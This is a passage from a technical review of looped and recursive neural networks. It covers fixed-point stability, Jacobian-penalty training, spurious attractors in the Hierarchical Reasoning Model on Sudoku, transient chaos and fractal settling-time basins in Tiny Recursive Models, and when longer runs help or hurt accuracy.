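If instability causes the loss of accuracy, making Ouro more stable should reduce the loss. Yang and colleagues tried this with a method called STARS, which they first developed on the four-digit addition task from earlier. They trained one-layer models with four loops and tested twelve combinations of normaliser and position. The normaliser's position mattered far more than its type. When the model normalised only inside each update, accuracy held for a while beyond four loops and then collapsed as the state drifted. Normalising the state after each update prevented the drift but led to poor answers.

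Several obvious remedies did not stop the drift. Adding layers before and after the loop did not change the pattern, and neither did penalizing the distance between consecutive states, even though that distance is what should go to zero. Training with random loop counts kept accuracy from degrading for much longer, but the state still drifted.

STARS combines random loop counts with a penalty on the Jacobian J of the step. The training loss is

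(1 − λ)·task loss + λ·‖Jv‖²,

where v is a direction of length 1 and λ is usually 0.1. Yang and colleagues intend the penalty to limit the spectral radius, and argue that earlier penalties on the Frobenius norm restrict the model too much. However, because their algorithm multiplies a random direction by J only once, the penalty is on average the same as the Frobenius-norm penalty that Bai and colleagues used for equilibrium models. The results below are therefore evidence for penalising the Jacobian in general, not for targeting the spectral radius in particular.

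Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 400,000 maths problems, once normally and once with STARS. The table shows the average accuracy (in per cent) on five maths benchmarks and the accuracy on GSM8K alone.

| Model | Average, 2 loops | Average, 4 loops | Average, 8 loops | GSM8K, 4 loops | GSM8K, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 | 75.2 | 58.2 |
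| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 | 82.0 | 74.5 |

GSM8K accuracy at eight loops was 20.5 points lower than at the best number of loops for the original model, and 8.3 points lower for STARS. STARS training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with only the random loop counts or only the penalty generally declined faster than those trained with both, so both parts seem to contribute.

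The remaining decline is more surprising than the improvement. Average accuracy still fell by almost 9 points between four loops and eight, even though STARS drew between 1 and 16 loops during training and its settings imply that roughly a sixth of the draws were eight or more. The plots of a state settling at a fixed point come from the addition task, and the evidence for Ouro covers only accuracy, so it is uncertain how far the fine-tuned Ouro settles.

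### Steady answers and harder problems

A model that keeps its accuracy over 128 loops has avoided overthinking, but it has not necessarily gained anything from the extra loops. Prairie and colleagues found that Parcae's gains level off near the average number of loops used in training. Its loss on new text after T loops closely follows

loss(T) = L∞ + Z·exp(−zT),

where L∞ is a floor that further looping cannot lower. That floor is about the loss the model reaches at its average training depth. Training with more loops lowers the floor but makes the approach to it slower. Average loss on ordinary text could hide gains on a few difficult problems, but the curve gives no sign that a stable Parcae model can keep improving simply by running longer.

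A model can also do the reverse, solving harder problems and then losing the answer as it settles. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a simplified looped transformer to decide which points in a graph are connected. After training with three loops on chains of four points, it solved chains of sixteen points perfectly with six loops. It missed connections with fewer loops and reported nonexistent ones with too many.

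Their analysis explains both failures. Let P be a matrix that spreads information from each point to its neighbours, and let E be a matrix whose entries are all equal. After t loops, the state is

E + c(t)·(P^(3ᵗ) − E), where c(t) = γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2).

Each loop triples the number of spreading steps, so three loops give 27 and six give 729. γ is learned in training and is below 1 whenever the training loops were too few to finish the training graphs. If γ = 0.999, then c is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six, 0.04 after eight and 0.00005 after nine. As c approaches 0, the state approaches E, in which every pair of points looks connected.

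On graphs with separate parts, this limit is stable but wrong. The right answer is available only in a window before the state settles, and training with more loops widens that window. The network has no input injection, so nothing restores the graph once it fades from the state. Injection might not solve the problem, because Buehlmaier's small transformer had it and still lost its answer while settling.

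### Do stable limits restrict reasoning?

Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stable limits are "desirable or restrictive for reasoning tasks". Stable limits could plausibly be restrictive, because a step that shrinks differences between states also tends to erase intermediate results unless the rest of the network keeps rewriting them. Requiring a model to settle may therefore make it harder to carry a long calculation from one loop to the next.

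Some evidence points this way. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, trained 730-million-parameter models with and without Parcae's form of input injection, which also shrinks the old state at each loop. In models that loop only their middle layers, the injection raised scores by 6.6 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks and by 2.5 on MMLU. It lowered them by 3.6 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and by 2.5 on GSM8K. The losses may be partly due to chance, since 3.6 points on MATH500 is 18 problems. The injection also supplies the text again at every loop, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability.

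Training for one fixed number of loops can also give better results at that number, as it did on GSM8K for the 1.6-billion-parameter models in the previous section when every loop kept its own storage. Huang and colleagues narrowed this gap by letting the model learn how often to train at each number of loops. Their model kept only the last loop's storage and scored 47.9% on GSM8K, about 3 points below the fixed-loop model with full storage. It matched that model's average on other benchmarks.

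Other results suggest that stability and good reasoning are compatible. With STARS, Ouro was more accurate at both four and eight loops, although a larger penalty (λ = 0.15 or 0.2) made it harder for the small addition model to learn at all. In Part I, a complete Huginn-style model beat an Ouro-style one of the same size on all ten benchmarks, using the same compute. Much of its advantage in maths came from looping only the middle layers, which raised the MATH500 score by 12 points before any injection was added. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* uses convergence as the signal to stop.

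So far, stability seems to reduce performance only modestly, and some of that loss looks avoidable. But none of these language-model comparisons controlled how many loops a problem needs, so they measure the loss at familiar difficulty and provide little evidence about problems that require longer runs than training did.

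## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: settling on a wrong answer

A language model writes many tokens, each with its own latent state, so it is hard to match a settled state to a wrong answer. Sudoku makes this easier, because each puzzle has exactly one solution. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM, a small looped network that solves about half of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026) studied HRM's failures in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and found that the network's state sometimes settles at a spurious fixed point, where the readout gives a wrong answer.

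### A fast module and a slow one

HRM has 27 million parameters and two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. The fast module updates its state using the puzzle and the slow module's state. After two fast updates, the slow module updates once, using the fast module's state. Two of these cycles make up a segment, and HRM runs for up to 16 segments. The readout uses only the slow module's state.

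Wang and colleagues chose this design because ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too soon, and further steps then achieve nothing. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new equilibrium to approach. For example, if the fast step is x → (x + s)/2 and s is 1, x approaches 1. When the slow module changes s to 3, x starts moving towards 3.

It is unclear how much the two modules matter. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained a recurrent transformer of the same size as HRM with a single state. It solved 51.4% of 500 hard puzzles, slightly more than HRM. But *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which HRM's smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), scored 15.5 percentage points lower on Sudoku with one state than with two. Ren and Liu avoid the question by treating a whole segment as one application of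 the learned step.

After each segment, a small component estimates the value of halting and of continuing. In training, halting earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the halting value in effect predicts whether the answer is right. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the original evaluation did not use this estimate and always ran the maximum number of segments.

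### Testing the fixed-point assumption

HRM's training scores the answer after every segment, but the gradient passes only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this one-step gradient with the first-term approximation used for equilibrium models, which assumes the state has reached a fixed point. Ren and Liu therefore asked whether HRM's state stops changing once the model has found the right answer.

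On Sudoku-Extreme, the set of hard puzzles that Wang and colleagues compiled, HRM appears to settle once it reaches a solution. Later segments left the answer unchanged. Rodrigues and Kang measured the slow state on 93 solved puzzles and found that its change per segment fell from about 3.0 to 0.09. They averaged the state over the cells of the grid first, so they would have missed movements that cancel out between cells.

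These test puzzles are about as hard as the training puzzles. Ren and Liu then made much easier ones by taking a complete grid and blanking out one row or one cell. HRM was stable on only about 75% of them. On one puzzle with a missing row, it output the right answer for two segments and then wrong ones. On another, with a single missing cell, it was wrong throughout. HRM outputs all 81 cells, so it can change the given clues.

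Ren and Liu attribute this to how HRM is trained. The training set contains only very hard puzzles, and the one-step gradient trains every segment to solve them within that segment. Nearly solved grids arise only as intermediate states, late in training, so HRM gets little training in keeping a good answer unchanged. The halting rule probably makes this worse, because training replaces a puzzle with a new one as soon as HRM halts on it.

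The easy puzzles show that the learned step can be unstable at a correct answer, but not that the gradient was inaccurate on the hard puzzles used in training. A more direct objection to the gradient approximation is that training applies it after every segment, including the earliest ones, when the state is still changing quickly.

### Four kinds of trajectory

Averaged over many hard puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it typically drops at first and then stays level for many segments, after which it either falls suddenly to zero or never gets there. The average hides these jumps because they come at different segments on different puzzles. If HRM solved 16 puzzles, one per segment, the error on each would fall to zero in a single segment, while the average would fall by a sixteenth per segment.

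Ren and Liu plotted the latent states along their first two principal components and identified four kinds of trajectory.

| Their name | Latent state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches a fixed point within a few segments | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps to a fixed point elsewhere | Wrong, then right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
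| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a fixed point | Wrong |

They illustrate each kind with an example but do not report how common it is.

### Rival fixed points on one puzzle

Ren and Liu took a puzzle of the non-trivial success type and started HRM from many points on the plotted plane. Runs that started near the correct fixed point reached it in one or two segments, while those that started near the misleading point stayed there for a long and variable number of segments, or for the whole run. A clear boundary separated the two regions. Ren and Liu conclude that both points are attractors, and that HRM "guesses" by keeping the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state.

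The plot supports the idea of competing regions, but the misleading point may not be a true attractor. HRM is deterministic when it runs, so a state inside the basin of a stable fixed point can never leave that basin, yet the original run on this puzzle moved away from the misleading point. The point could instead be a saddle, which could easily look like an attractor on a two-dimensional plot. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, found such saddles in other puzzle-solving networks. Some of the non-trivial failures might therefore have escaped in a longer run.

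### Telling true fixed points from false ones

A true fixed point should give a grid that obeys the rules. Ren and Liu measure this by counting conflicts. For every row, column and 3×3 box, they count how often each digit appears and add one for each repeat:

E = sum over all rows, columns and boxes, and over all digits, of max(count − 1, 0).

A legal grid has E = 0. Changing one 5 to a 3 in a solved grid gives E = 3, because the row, the column and the box each now contain two 3s.

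Ren and Liu computed E for states around the correct and misleading points, and found that the misleading one lay in a shallow dip. On the straight line from there to the correct point, E first rose slightly and then fell to zero. This may explain why HRM gets stuck, since a small move straight towards the solution increases E. They caution that it is premature to say HRM actually minimises E. The dip also appears on a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space, so E may decrease in some other direction.

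E does not depend on the clues, so a legal grid in which HRM has overwritten a clue also has E = 0. If E = 0 and all the clues are intact, the answer must be right, because the puzzle has only one solution.

### Three remedies and their gains

If HRM settles at the first fixed point it reaches, new attempts may lead it to a better one. Ren and Liu first tried adding noise to the latent state. This sometimes solved a puzzle that HRM had failed, but it usually disrupted the computation. They then developed three other methods.

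- **Data augmentation** changes the training. For each training puzzle, they added an easier copy with some of the blanks filled in. HRM then no longer failed on very easy puzzles or drifted away from correct answers.
- **Input perturbation** gives HRM equivalent versions of the same puzzle. Swapping all the 1s and 2s, for example, produces another valid puzzle, and swapping them back in its solution solves the original. Ren and Liu used nine such relabelled versions.
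- **Combining checkpoints** runs ten saved versions of the weights from the second half of one training run, about 1,000 updates apart.

The table gives the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved. The last two methods run the model several times on each puzzle, discard runs that fail to halt within the limit, and choose the answer by voting over the remaining answers.

| Method at test time | Original training | With data augmentation |
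|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Combining checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Input perturbation | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Input perturbation helps most on its own, adding 18.2 points. Data augmentation adds only 4.9 points to a single run but 15.1 when combined with checkpoints. The full combination cuts the error rate from 45.0% to 3.1%, but takes at least 90 runs per puzzle if each checkpoint runs on every relabelled version.

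The pattern was different on Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes. Combining checkpoints raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and finish raised it only to 76.7%. Using both gave 93.3%. The comparison favours checkpoints because there were ten of them, while swapping gives only one new version of each maze. Ren and Liu found that most maze failures came from instability late in the run, and that spurious fixed points were rarer than on Sudoku.

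### What the gains prove about the cause

The gains show that HRM's trained weights can solve most of the puzzles a single run fails on, but they don't prove that a spurious fixed point caused those failures.

Relabelling a puzzle changes the injected input and therefore the step, so the relabelled puzzle may have no misleading point to get stuck at. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) confirmed on small 4×4 Sudoku networks that changing the input can remove a wrong attractor. Using a different checkpoint also changes the step. A run that wanders without settling could benefit from a fresh attempt as much as one that is stuck.

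Voting can also improve accuracy whatever the cause of the errors. If nine independent runs each had a 55% chance of being right, a majority would be right about 62% of the time. The vote would be right more often if the wrong runs gave different answers or failed to halt. Ren and Liu's results do not separate the benefit of new attempts from the benefit of discarding runs that the halting signal rejects.

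Adding noise to the latent state is a cleaner test, because the puzzle and the weights stay the same. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reports such a test on TRM. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the right answer, while the other 92 stayed in the same region as the original run. The same learned step could therefore reach the right answer with noise added. However, the original run had oscillated in that region without converging, so the 8 successful runs do not show that the region contained a fixed point.

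Voting is a poor way to choose the answer when so few runs succeed. On a validation set of several puzzle types, Sghaier and colleagues raised accuracy from 80.0% to 94.6% by picking the run with the highest halting score. Picking the most common answer raised it to 86.2%. On Sudoku-Extreme, adding noise and choosing runs by halting score raised TRM's accuracy from 87.28% to 98.75%.

### Guessing or refining?

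HRM does better with repeated attempts, which Ren and Liu take as further evidence that it guesses. They argue that deliberate reasoning should depend less on the number of attempts. This argument is weak, because a systematic search that tries options in random order can also benefit from restarting.

Rodrigues and Kang instead describe HRM as gradually refining a solution. Freezing the slow state near the start of the run lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later lowered the share by less. Copying a later slow state into an early segment raised the share by up to 0.8 points. But these results are averages over 1,000 puzzles, and sudden jumps at different times in different puzzles would produce the same pattern. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, and the plots of individual puzzles are better evidence about how HRM reaches a solution.

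### Attractors in related analyses

Efstathiou and Balwani's *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (2026) largely supports Ren and Liu's account. They found that TRM's trajectories on Sudoku-Extreme separate within the first few steps and descend into local minima that depend on the starting state. Failed runs levelled off at a high loss instead of continuing to explore. Adding noise to the starting answer and making more attempts brought accuracy close to the best then reported, without retraining. *Resample the Answer* (2026) describes this use of noise as a proof of concept.

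However, the state can keep moving after the loss has levelled off, as DT-Net's does when it cycles on solved mazes. Efstathiou and Balwani report that TRM's internal features fall into roughly periodic patterns, so some of the attractors they describe may be cycles. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's slow state kept oscillating on 107 failed puzzles, which fits Ren and Liu's trivial failures better than their non-trivial ones. These measurements describe the failed puzzles as a group, so the state may still have settled on some of them.

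Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, approach stability mathematically. They rewrite HRM's updates as a differential equation,

dz/dt = F(z, x) − z,

where z is the state, x the puzzle and F the learned update. The equation has the same fixed points as the repeated step z → F(z, x), but their stability can differ. The differential equation is stable at a fixed point if every eigenvalue of F's Jacobian has a real part below 1, whereas repetition needs every eigenvalue to lie within the unit circle. With an eigenvalue of −1.5, the differential equation settles but the repeated step overshoots further each time.

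The Contraction Mapping Model is trained with penalties that encourage a stable fixed point at the solution. Checking the full stability condition would take too much computation, so the training enforces only one necessary part of it, that the diagonal entries of the Jacobian average less than 1. A Jacobian with eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5 would pass, since its diagonal entries average zero, although the fixed point would be unstable. With 5 million parameters, the network solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme.

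This result fits Ren and Liu's view that HRM lacks stability at correct answers. But Es'kin and Smorkalov also added noise, a penalty that keeps the states of different puzzles apart, and other changes, so the gain may not come from stability. Their penalties also do not rule out spurious fixed points, because making one fixed point stable does not remove the others.

### A small residual with a wrong answer

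Trusting HRM's answer whenever the residual is small would reject runs that have not settled, but accept every non-trivial failure. A stopping rule based on the residual could also end a run too soon and return the wrong answer if the run barely changes for a while before jumping to the solution.

How much this matters depends on how many failures settle. If HRM solves 55% of puzzles and settles on all of those, plus a tenth of the puzzles it fails, then about 92% of its settled answers are right. If it settles on half of the puzzles it fails, about 71% are right. Rodrigues and Kang's measurements suggest that settling is a useful sign of a correct answer on hard Sudoku, but they do not include the proportion of failures that settle.

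The halting signal can provide information that the residual lacks, because it is trained to predict whether the answer is correct. Sghaier and colleagues found that TRM's raw halting score, averaged over 100 validation puzzles, ended near +6 on puzzles the model solved and near −6 on those it failed. The signal is still a learned prediction and may be less reliable on unfamiliar puzzles. For Sudoku, checking the answer against the rules and the clues takes little computation and catches every wrong answer, whether or not the state has settled.

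## Tiny Recursive Models on hard Sudoku: unfinished work and transient chaos

Some of HRM's failed runs settle on a wrong grid, but others are still changing when they reach the step limit. Those unfinished runs may never reach the solution, or they may just need more steps. Experiments on HRM's smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), show that on very hard Sudoku, many of TRM's unfinished runs need only more steps.

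### One small network with two states

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that updates two states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate reasoning. The network updates the reasoning state six times, using the puzzle and both states, and then updates the answer state once without using the puzzle. Three of these cycles, or 21 uses of the network, make up one step, which corresponds to a segment in HRM. The limit is normally 16 steps.

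HRM is trained with a one-step gradient that relies on the network's state having reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that the state is still far from one when the gradient is applied. TRM's training instead sends the gradient through all seven updates of the last cycle, which doesn't require a fixed point. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the repeated updates with a fixed-point solver slowed training and made the network generalise worse. TRM's design therefore doesn't require it to settle, although training does score its answer after every step.

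The version that reached 87.4% mixes information between cells using a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with fixed learned weights. A version that uses attention instead reached 74.7%.

### Running for 512 steps instead of 16

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran trained TRMs for 512 steps without changing the weights. They used 1,000 puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme test set, all taken from a list of especially hard puzzles collected on a players' forum.

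| Network | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Share of puzzles unsolved at step 16 that it solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 69.4% |
| MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Attention, separate training run | 52.1% | 72.6% | 43.0% |

These figures count a puzzle as solved if the network produced the right grid at any step, so they could overstate the performance of a network that reaches the answer by chance and then loses it. The main attention network lost only 16 of its 875 solutions and had recovered all of them by step 512. The MLP network never lost one.

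Krishna and colleagues divide the puzzles into three groups. For the main attention network, 592 were early (solved by step 16), 283 were late (solved between steps 17 and 512) and 125 were persistent (still unsolved at step 512). Half of the late puzzles took 62 steps or fewer.

The network solves a smaller share of the remaining puzzles as it runs longer. In steps 17 to 32, it solved 68 of the 408 unsolved puzzles, or 17%. The reported quartiles imply that about 196 puzzles were still unsolved at step 130. From there to step 512, the network solved about 2% of the remaining puzzles per 16 steps. A longer run would probably solve some of the puzzles still unsolved at step 512, but the falling rate gives little reason to expect that it would solve all of them.

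Longer runs also help a simplified TRM with a single state. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reports that accuracy on the full test set rose from 85.1% after 8 steps to 91.2% after 16, 94.8% after 32 and 96.7% after 64, although training used at most 16. Each doubling removed roughly 40% of the remaining errors.

### The jump at the solving step

To see what happens when a run finishes, Krishna and colleagues aligned the runs at the step where each one reached its solution. They measured movement as the change in a state divided by its previous length. In late runs of the attention network, the answer state typically changed by 24% in the step before the solution and by 88% in the solving step. In 99.3% of these runs, the change in the solving step was the answer state's largest so far. Movement then fell more than tenfold.

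The decoded grid had often changed at earlier steps too, but the answer state changed much less at those steps, so writing new digits does not by itself explain the jump.

In the MLP network, the reasoning state moved as much in the eight steps before the solution as in the eight steps before those, so the amount of movement does not indicate that a solution is near. If the state were gradually converging to a fixed point, the residual would shrink on the way to the answer.

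After solving a puzzle, the networks' states change so little that they are settled for practical purposes. The Sudoku runs used 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, too few to tell whether the change reaches zero. When the researchers replayed a maze-solving TRM in 64-bit arithmetic, the change in its reasoning state fell to about a millionth of the state's length on mazes where it matched the reference path.

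### Stable along the path without being a contraction

A settled state need not be stable in every direction at every step. Krishna and colleagues compared two kinds of growth, both computed from the Jacobian J at the current state. Let d be a vector of length 1 in the direction in which the state is about to move. Growth along the direction of travel is

γ = ‖J·d‖,

the factor by which one step multiplies a small disturbance in that direction. Worst-case growth is the largest value of ‖J·v‖ over all vectors v of length 1, which is the largest singular value of J. The table gives medians for the attention network, from 50 puzzles per group.

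| Step | Group | Growth along the direction of travel | Share of states where it is below 1 | Worst-case growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Early | 0.83 | 74% | 25.7 |
| 16 | Late | 2.28 | 24% | 392 |
| 16 | Persistent | 3.44 | 12% | 529 |
| 512 | Early | 0.25 | 96% | 26.8 |
| 512 | Late | 0.31 | 92% | 26.9 |
| 512 | Persistent | 2.09 | 30% | 317 |

When moves are small, growth along the direction of travel is close to the length of the next move divided by the length of the current one. A value of 0.25 means that each move is about a quarter as long as the last. The value for persistent puzzles is 2.09, but their moves cannot keep doubling because the state stays bounded. These moves are evidently too large for the linear approximation.

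Worst-case growth exceeded 1 at every one of the 750 states examined, including the solved ones. The learned step is therefore not a contraction in ordinary distance, even near a solution. The solved states are still stable, and the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) shows why. It enlarges the disturbance (0, 1) tenfold, but the result lies almost entirely in the first coordinate, which the matrix halves at each step. After eight steps the disturbance is smaller than at the start, and after sixteen it is about 0.005.

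Whether a step counts as a contraction also depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates, with the second weighted 100 times as much as the first, the same matrix shrinks every disturbance to at most 0.6 of its size.

The attention network behaves similarly. The fastest-growing direction lies almost entirely in the answer state, and one step turns a disturbance along it mainly into a change in the reasoning state. That change has almost no overlap with the fastest-growing direction at the next step. Krishna and colleagues disturbed solved states along the fastest-growing direction by a ten-thousandth of the state's length. The disturbance grew about 24-fold in one step but had shrunk to a tenth of its original size after 16 steps.

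The MLP network recovers less reliably. The same kind of disturbance grew 6.6-fold at first in this network and was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps, though with wide uncertainty. The network's solved states held for the rest of the run, so they were stable against naturally arising disturbances. The experiment was too short to show whether the largest artificial disturbances eventually die out.

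In unsolved states, disturbances in every direction tested, even random ones, grew until the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs was about equal to the norm of the state vector. In the attention network, a small change to the reasoning state at step 256 typically grew by a factor of 1.7 per step on persistent puzzles and shrank by a quarter per step on solved ones. A run this sensitive before it settles on a solution fits the definition of transient chaos.

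### Maps of the settling time

Lai and colleagues studied the same sensitivity by varying the starting state. They kept the network and the puzzle fixed, took one random starting state z₀ and two random directions u and v at right angles, and ran the network from every point

z₀ + a·u + b·v

on a 200 × 200 grid of values for a and b. They then coloured each point by the number of steps until the decoded answer stopped changing. TRM itself solved visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in this study. The Sudoku maps come from Equilibrium Reasoners and the main maze maps from Fixed-Point Reasoners, both designed to converge, and a fine-tuned Parcae model did arithmetic puzzles.

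On easy problems, large areas of the map had the same colour. On hard ones, fast and slow starts lay next to each other in patterns that showed finer detail as the researchers zoomed in. They call these patterns "fractal basins". Runs from different regions end in the same place but take different lengths of time, so the regions are not basins of attraction for different answers.

To compare many maps, they computed the basin entropy. This divides the map into small boxes and averages

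−Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ

over the boxes, where pᵢ is the share of points in a box with a particular settling time. A box where every run takes 20 steps scores 0. If half take 20 and half take 35, it scores 0.69. On all the tasks, maps with longer average settling times had higher entropy.

Part of that correlation is built into the measure. Runs that all finish within four steps can have at most four different settling times, while runs that take up to 200 steps can have many more, so the entropy can rise without any fractal structure. A better test is how quickly the chance that two starting points have different settling times falls as the points get closer. This chance scales as a power of the distance between them. With a smooth boundary the exponent is 1, so halving the distance halves the chance. With an exponent of 0.2, halving the distance lowers the chance by only 13%.

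Lai and colleagues also ran this test. Some networks produced true fractals, while others produced "slim fractals", whose boundaries become simpler at finer scales. In networks with slim fractals, the sensitivity to the starting point fades once the change is small enough, so Lai and colleagues' claim that even an infinitesimal change can lengthen a run by orders of magnitude is too strong for those networks.

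### Nearly correct answers that delay a run

Saddle points explain how a deterministic network can be so sensitive and still reach the same answer from almost every start. A saddle attracts the state in most directions and repels it in a few. If the distance from the saddle along a repelling direction grows by 10% per step, a run that starts at a distance of 0.01 takes about 48 steps to reach a distance of 1, and a run that starts at 0.0001 takes about 97. Two neighbouring runs can also leave the saddle on opposite sides and then take different routes.

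Lai and colleagues compared a fast and a slow run that started close together. The slow run passed near a saddle, where the readout was an almost correct grid with repeated digits. In mazes, the equivalent was a path into a dead end. They used the fast Lyapunov indicator to locate where routes split. It measures how far apart the decoded outputs of neighbouring runs get before they meet again at the solution. The network also changed its answer more often per step on puzzles with high values.

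This account does not fully match what Krishna and colleagues measured in TRM. A state near a single saddle should move slowly, but the reasoning state in late runs was still changing by 76% of its length at step 16. Those runs may be wandering over a larger unstable set that includes both cycles and saddle points. Such a set can also produce transient chaos, but neither study tested whether this happens in TRM on Sudoku.

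### How wrong answers lose their stability

A small experiment by Lai and colleagues suggests where the saddles come from. They trained a looped transformer to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns modulo 3, which means keeping only each number's remainder after division by 3. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. For example, x + y = 0 and x + 2y = 1 have the solution x = 2, y = 1, because 2 + 1 = 3 leaves remainder 0 and 2 + 2 = 4 leaves remainder 1.

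Early in training, the network had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. Each run moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point and stopped. All the Lyapunov exponents were negative, so there was no chaos, and the maps of settling time were not fractal.

After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles, as shown by unstable eigenvalues in the Jacobian. Runs began to converge on the true solution, and accuracy and basin entropy rose abruptly at the same time. These saddles still slowed runs down but no longer trapped them.

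The instability came from the difficult part of the problem, the unknowns that require solving several equations together. Only these unknowns produced positive Lyapunov exponents. The others follow by direct substitution, as when x = 2 and x + y = 1 give y = 2.

In this experiment, chaos appeared when the network became able to leave wrong answers. The earlier network settled quickly and smoothly, but usually on a wrong answer. This result could also explain the two kinds of failure in HRM and TRM. A wrong answer that training has turned into a saddle would delay a run, while one that is still stable would trap it. This explanation is plausible, but it extends a finding from one small network, and no one has checked it by following the wrong fixed points of HRM or TRM through training.

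### Are slowdowns inevitable?

Lai and colleagues conclude that such slowdowns are "an inevitable consequence of problem hardness" in modern AI models. The best argument for this is that similar behaviour appears in solvers with very different designs. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012), in *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, solved puzzles with a hand-designed set of differential equations and found long chaotic searches on hard ones. The probability that their solver was still searching at time t fell roughly as

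p(t) ∝ exp(−κt),

where κ is the escape rate. They proposed −log₁₀ κ as a scale of difficulty, so that each extra point means a search ten times as long, and it agreed well with human ratings. *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos* (2018) found that random Sudoku puzzles are hardest at a critical number of clues, and that this peak persists across different solvers.

Difficulty thus depends partly on the puzzle. But Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai also stress that the dynamics characterise both the problem and the algorithm. The TRM data show how much the algorithm matters. Sudoku-Extreme rates each puzzle by how often a conventional solver backtracks. In the attention network, the median rating was 27 for early puzzles, 24 for late ones and 20 for persistent ones. The puzzles the network never solved were, if anything, slightly easier for the conventional solver.

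All of these puzzles are very hard, and the narrow range may hide a broader relationship between rating and solving time. Both main networks solved all 100 puzzles in an easier set within 16 steps. Among the hardest puzzles, however, the rating hardly predicts which ones will take TRM a long time.

The NP-completeness of Sudoku doesn't settle the question either. It applies to grids of unlimited size and means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every puzzle in time polynomial in the grid size. It sets no minimum number of steps for a particular 9×9 puzzle, and it doesn't imply that a slow search is chaotic.

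The selection of maps weakens the claim further. Lai and colleagues excluded a map if fewer than 90% of its starts reached the same final answer, or if more than 1% hit the step limit. This makes sense for a study of settling times, but it removes the puzzles on which a network often fails. The entropy correlation also measures difficulty by the network's own running time, so it shows that slow problems have complicated maps rather than that hard problems must be slow.

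Some of the slowness is avoidable. Park and Rusch traced part of the settling time of two reasoners to slow oscillations near the solution. They also built the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, which lets parts of its state rotate without affecting the computation and whose convergence is measured ignoring this rotation. It settled faster than the two reasoners and matched or beat recent models on Sudoku, mazes and small visual puzzles. These results mostly concern the time needed to settle near an answer, whereas the saddles delay the search for one. The evidence fits the claim that networks that search by repeated updates will often, though not inevitably, take long, irregular routes on hard problems, and that design and training affect how long the routes are and which problems cause them.

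### When longer runs stay safe

Viakhirev and colleagues studied when running a network for more steps than in training helps and when it hurts. They trained small networks to run for 16 steps on Sudoku, graph search and addition, then tested them for up to 128 steps on harder problems with inputs of the same size. The harder problems had more blank cells, longer paths or longer chains of carried digits. They classified each trained network by its largest Lyapunov exponent per step as settling (below −0.05), marginal (from −0.05 to 0.05) or drifting (above 0.05).

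Of the 164 networks that learned their task adequately, 17 were settling, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy in long runs. Of the marginal networks, 30% lost more than 10 points, as did 22% of the drifting ones.

Once a network's state is settling, its decoded answer can't change if all the remaining moves add up to less than the distance needed to change it. For example, if the state could move by up to 0.25 in any direction without changing the answer, and the next move has length 0.1 with each later move half as long as the one before, the moves add up to 0.2 and the answer stays the same. A small residual alone isn't enough, because shrinking moves can still add up to a large distance, as in the earlier example x → x + 1/x. The same argument applies to wrong answers, so a network that settles on one will keep it.

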